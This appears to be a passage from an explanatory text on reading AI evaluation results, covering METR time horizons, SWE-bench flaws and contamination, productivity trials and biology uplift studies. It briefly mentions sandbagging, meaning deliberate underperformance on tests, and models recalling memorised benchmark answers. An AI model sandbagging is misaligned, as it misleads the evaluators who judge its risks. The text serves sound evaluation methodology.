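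### A statement for Claude Opus 4.6

The estimate for Opus 4.6 needs an allowance for the analysis choices that the bootstrap leaves out. METR's lowest noise-corrected value with the full suite was 6 hours 49 minutes. The highest defensible value is about 17.6 hours, which applies the largest correction for failed human attempts to the reported 12 hours. This allowance doesn't use the value for private tasks alone, because the bootstrap already accounts for the choice of tasks.

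The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 11 hours. If all values in the range are equally plausible, the analysis choices contribute a standard uncertainty of 0.27 in natural logarithms. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of about 11, which corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 0.62 from the choice of tasks. That interval is probably a little too narrow for Opus 4.6, which is closer to the edge of the suite. Combining the two uncertainties in quadrature gives 0.68 and a 90% range from about 3.6 to 33 hours.

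The target sentence has to name the kind of task, because, as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports, companies' own data on real work show far shorter task lengths. A suitable statement would be:

Claude Opus 4.6 has an even chance of completing a self-contained software task, like those in METR's suite, that takes a skilled newcomer to the project about 11 hours. The true task length for an even chance could be from about 3.6 to 33 hours. The estimate comes from the model's success rates on 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The range allows for the choice of tasks, the shape of the success curve, random errors in the human times and failed human attempts. The estimate depends most on experts' judgement of how long the longest tasks take, because people have completed few of those tasks while being timed.

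## Inferring what AI systems can do outside the test

METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 covers only tasks like those in METR's suite. Most people who read a test score want to know something else, such as how much a system would speed up a team of programmers or whether it could help someone cause harm. The score is a biased proxy for these abilities, and it can overstate or understate them.

Weak elicitation is a common cause of bias. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a system can do.

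| Cause | Effect on the score | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Repeat the test with better tools and a larger budget |
| The system refuses, or deliberately does badly | Too low | Read the transcripts of failed attempts |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Too low | Ask experts to review the failures |
| The system saw the questions in training | Too high | Use new, unpublished questions |
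| The grader accepts wrong answers | Too high | Ask experts to review the passes |
| The tasks are tidier than real work | Too high | Measure scores and real results on the same cases |

The target sentence has to specify who is using the system. If evaluators test a model with poor tools, the score will understate what a skilled team could get out of it, but it may be about right for ordinary users, whose tools are also poor.

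### When a score is a lower bound

An evaluator can treat a score as a lower bound on the success rate outside the test under four assumptions:

1. The grader passed only work that was really complete.
2. The system did not rely on having seen the questions or answers before.
3. The tasks outside the test are no harder than those in it.
4. Users have tools and a budget at least as good as the evaluator's.

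Even then, sampling error means that the evaluator should quote the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the score itself.

The first assumption can fail badly. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. If another agent passes 50% of those tasks, including that 38%, it has completed only 12 of every 62 tasks that required action, or 19%.

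The third is usually the hardest to defend. A benchmark needs clear instructions and a reliable way to check answers, and much real work has neither. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. Models may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of tasks used in benchmarks.

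One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something. *Open-World Evaluations* notes that only estimates of average performance need large samples. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. After the model completed one of them, AISI concluded that it is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has gained access to the network. AISI limited the claim to weakly defended systems because, as it warned, its ranges are easier targets than real networks.

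### Why a failed test is rarely an upper bound

An evaluator who treats a low score as an upper bound on a system's ability must make different assumptions: that nobody will get more out of the system than the evaluator did, that the system performed as well as it could under the test conditions, that the grader accepted every correct answer, and that real tasks are no easier than the test. The first assumption covers everyone who will ever use the system, including people who will have better tools next year.

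Suppose a system fails all 30 attempts. By the earlier calculation, its success rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, but only for attempts with the same prompts, tools and budget. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to deal with because it would affect all 30 attempts and a larger budget would not remove it.

Models need more tokens for longer tasks, so, as AISI points out, a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first. A run that stops at the limit is a censored observation rather than a failure. AISI estimates that one of its ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have recorded zero for all of them.

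*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a broader AISI study with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. According to The Decoder, larger computing budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent. Gains were notable in cybersecurity and software, and newer models benefited most. Gains were weak on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, perhaps because the models either know the answer or don't. An evaluator therefore can't correct every low score by the same factor. The study used one fairly simple agent set-up, and the paper calls its results a conservative lower bound on what more computing can achieve.

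Tools and prompts can matter even more than budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Treating 33% as the model's ceiling would have underestimated its performance by a factor of nearly two. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that on some agent tasks METR found larger differences between levels of elicitation than between versions of a model.

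### Both biases in one benchmark

Those programming problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source projects. A model reads the description and changes the code, and then an automatic grader runs tests that the model has not seen. AI developers routinely reported scores on the benchmark until early 2026.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for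 features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, so if the audit found every flaw, wrongly rejected answers could have lowered o3's score by at most about 16 percentage points. This limit is less certain for other models, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, and a test that accepts o3's solution could still reject a different correct one.

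The audit also found a bias in the opposite direction. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description, so it must have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

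To see how the two biases combine, suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. The 400 is invented, and the 31 is GPT-5.2's figure, assuming all 31 problems are among the 82. If we treat the flawed problems as unscored, we can apply the method for missing outcomes.

| Treatment of the 82 flawed problems | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Accept the grader's results | 80.0% |
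| Count all 82 as failures | 73.8% |
| Count all 82 as successes | 90.2% |
| Leave them out | 88.3% |

Leaving these problems out assumes that the model would do as well on fair versions of them as on the rest. That is doubtful, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with.

The range from 73.8% to 90.2% accounts for the flawed tests but not for memory. The model may also have remembered fixes for some of the other 369 problems it passed. If it would have failed a tenth of them without that help, the lower end falls to 66.4%. OpenAI did not estimate how many passes depended on memory, so its audit limits only how far the score could be too low. For the same reason, the audit does not establish the company's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement. It shows only that memory could explain recent gains.

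Nobody could do this calculation from the total score alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every question, because a rising total can reflect either better models or leaked questions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a human check found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers put the share at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 19.7%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the lower count and 14.4% by the higher one. Some of those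 passes may be sound, but broken tasks don't always lower the score.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that a project would use. METR (2026) measured both on the same patches (proposed code changes). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches written by AI to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether an AI or a person had written each patch.

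Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for this. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the automatic grader. METR's figures imply that a little under 60% of the models' patches passed the grader, and that the approval rate was about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

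METR's standard error for the gap, 2.7 points, leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points, which gives the gap a second standard error of about 3.3 points. Combining the two widens the 95% interval from 19 to 29 points to roughly 16 to 33, which is still clearly above zero. Without any adjustment, the gap would be 34.9 points, so its size also depends on the assumption that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch whoever wrote it.

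METR also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as one in six, which is still much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies counted different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, in problems that o3 often failed, while METR looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected. METR's count therefore leaves out patches that failed an unfair test but were also wrong.

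The approval rate is best read as an estimate of how often these models' first attempts were good enough, which is less often than the benchmark suggests. It isn't an upper bound on what the models could do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems with code quality. Later models may also do better than the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

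### Perceived and measured speed

People who use AI tools can also report how much the tools help, but their reports are another proxy. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared such reports with measured working times for 16 programmers on projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

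The ratio of measured to perceived time is 1.19/0.80, so the programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Dividing by 1.5 to correct for overestimation would give a factor of two, but this assumes that different people, using newer tools and answering a different question, make the same error. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group in the survey, which suggests that the bias depends on who answers.

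A new measurement would be better than a correction, but METR (2026) found that getting one had become difficult. Its second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
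| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Some programmers refused to take part in METR's trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI would probably have helped most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI and says the data are only very weak evidence of the benefit's size. "Probable underestimate" would be more accurate than "lower bound", especially as METR doubts the times recorded by people who ran several agents at once.

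METR reported the result for returning programmers as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. A reader could easily mistake a negative speedup for a slowdown, which the wording "tasks took 18% less time with AI" would have prevented. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, may have made this mistake, since it states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The estimate had moved from 19% longer to 18% shorter, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two trials as independent.

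### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the gap between test and target affects safety decisions. Language models do well on written biology tests, which raises the concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Two studies from February 2026 measured how much models from mid-2025 helped novices, one with written and computer-based tasks and the other in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were not using the models to their full capability.

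Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off, which removed one limit on the help the models could give.

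| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated from all tasks together | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows the outcome that Hong and colleagues chose in advance as their main one. The result is almost uninformative because only nine people completed the core tasks. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

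The last row comes from a Bayesian model that combines all the tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this model after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. The Bayesian model gives an 85.5% probability that language models help with a typical task of this kind. The two upper limits of 2.62 match by coincidence. Participants with language models also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

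The intervals for the written and laboratory studies, 2.63 to 6.87 and 0.74 to 2.62, don't quite overlap, so written tests probably overstate how much these models helped novices with practical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't recognise wrong answers, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the studies used different people, tasks and measures of success, so dividing other test results by the ratio of the two estimates wouldn't reliably correct them.

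### Wording the trial's result

"AI does not help novices make viruses" misrepresents the trial, because a failure to detect an effect isn't evidence that the effect is zero. "AI makes novices 40% more successful" is wrong too, because it leaves out an interval that includes no effect and a small harmful one. A better statement would be:

In a 2025 trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed a series of laboratory tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. A later analysis of all the tasks estimates that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate applies to novices with a few hours of training in using mid-2025 models.

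Newer models may be better at the work than those in the trial, and people may be better at using them. Treating 1.4 as a lower bound for today's models would require evidence that they are at least as helpful in a laboratory, and the interval would still include values below 1. The upper limit of 2.62 is even less useful for newer models. It describes the average participant, so even for the models in the trial it does not cover a determined person with better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

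### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers face the same difficulty when they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In some 2026 safety reports, they say they "cannot rule out" that it has. Let T be the dangerous level, and suppose the evidence supports a range from L to U for the model's ability.

| Position of the range | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| L is above T | "The model has reached this level." |
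| U is below T | "The model has not reached this level." |
| T is between L and U | "We cannot rule out that the model has reached this level." |

The phrase describes the developer's evidence more than the model. It means only that U is not below T. The range might barely reach T or lie almost entirely above it, and a developer that had run no tests could truthfully write the same sentence. The phrase alone is close to the bottom of the ladder of forms. It is also compatible with its apparent opposite. For example, the laboratory trial can't rule out that language models doubled novices' success on a typical task, and it also can't rule out that they made no difference.

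Becker and colleagues use the phrase more informatively. They write that the influence of flaws in their experiment "cannot be entirely ruled out", but add that such flaws are unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown, so readers know how seriously to take the caveat.

Two kinds of evidence would let a developer drop the phrase. A genuine success on a task that requires the dangerous ability would raise the lower bound, L, above the threshold, T. Failures would lower the upper bound, U, but only if they meet the conditions for an upper bound. If T is a success rate of 1%, the 95% limit falls below it only after 299 independent attempts without a success, and that limit applies only to the tools and budget in the test. Read strictly, the phrase would remain true of almost any capable model, because no number of failures rules out success with better elicitation. A developer should therefore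 state in advance what evidence would be enough to drop it, such as repeated failures by a skilled outside team with a specified budget.

As with the bridge repair, the reason to act on such a statement is that failing to act when needed could do more harm than acting unnecessarily. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, waiting for L to pass T could mean waiting until someone has misused the model. Weak elicitation also tends to make test results too low, and users may be able to draw more ability out of a model after its release as tools improve.

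The case against acting is that the phrase gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether the risk is high enough to justify precautions. Precautions also burden legitimate users, such as researchers who lose help with their work. And if developers attach the phrase to every model, readers will learn to ignore it, as they do with "figures should be treated with caution".

The argument from unequal costs is strong enough to justify precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse while better tests are under way. For costly or permanent restrictions, a developer should at least give a rough probability. An invented example of a fuller statement would be:

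The model failed all 60 attempts at the task, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, so its success rate under those conditions is probably below 5%. We think there is a 10% to 30% chance that a skilled team with better tools could raise the success rate above 10%, the level at which our policy requires extra safeguards. We have applied those safeguards and will review them after an outside team has spent a month trying to make the model succeed.
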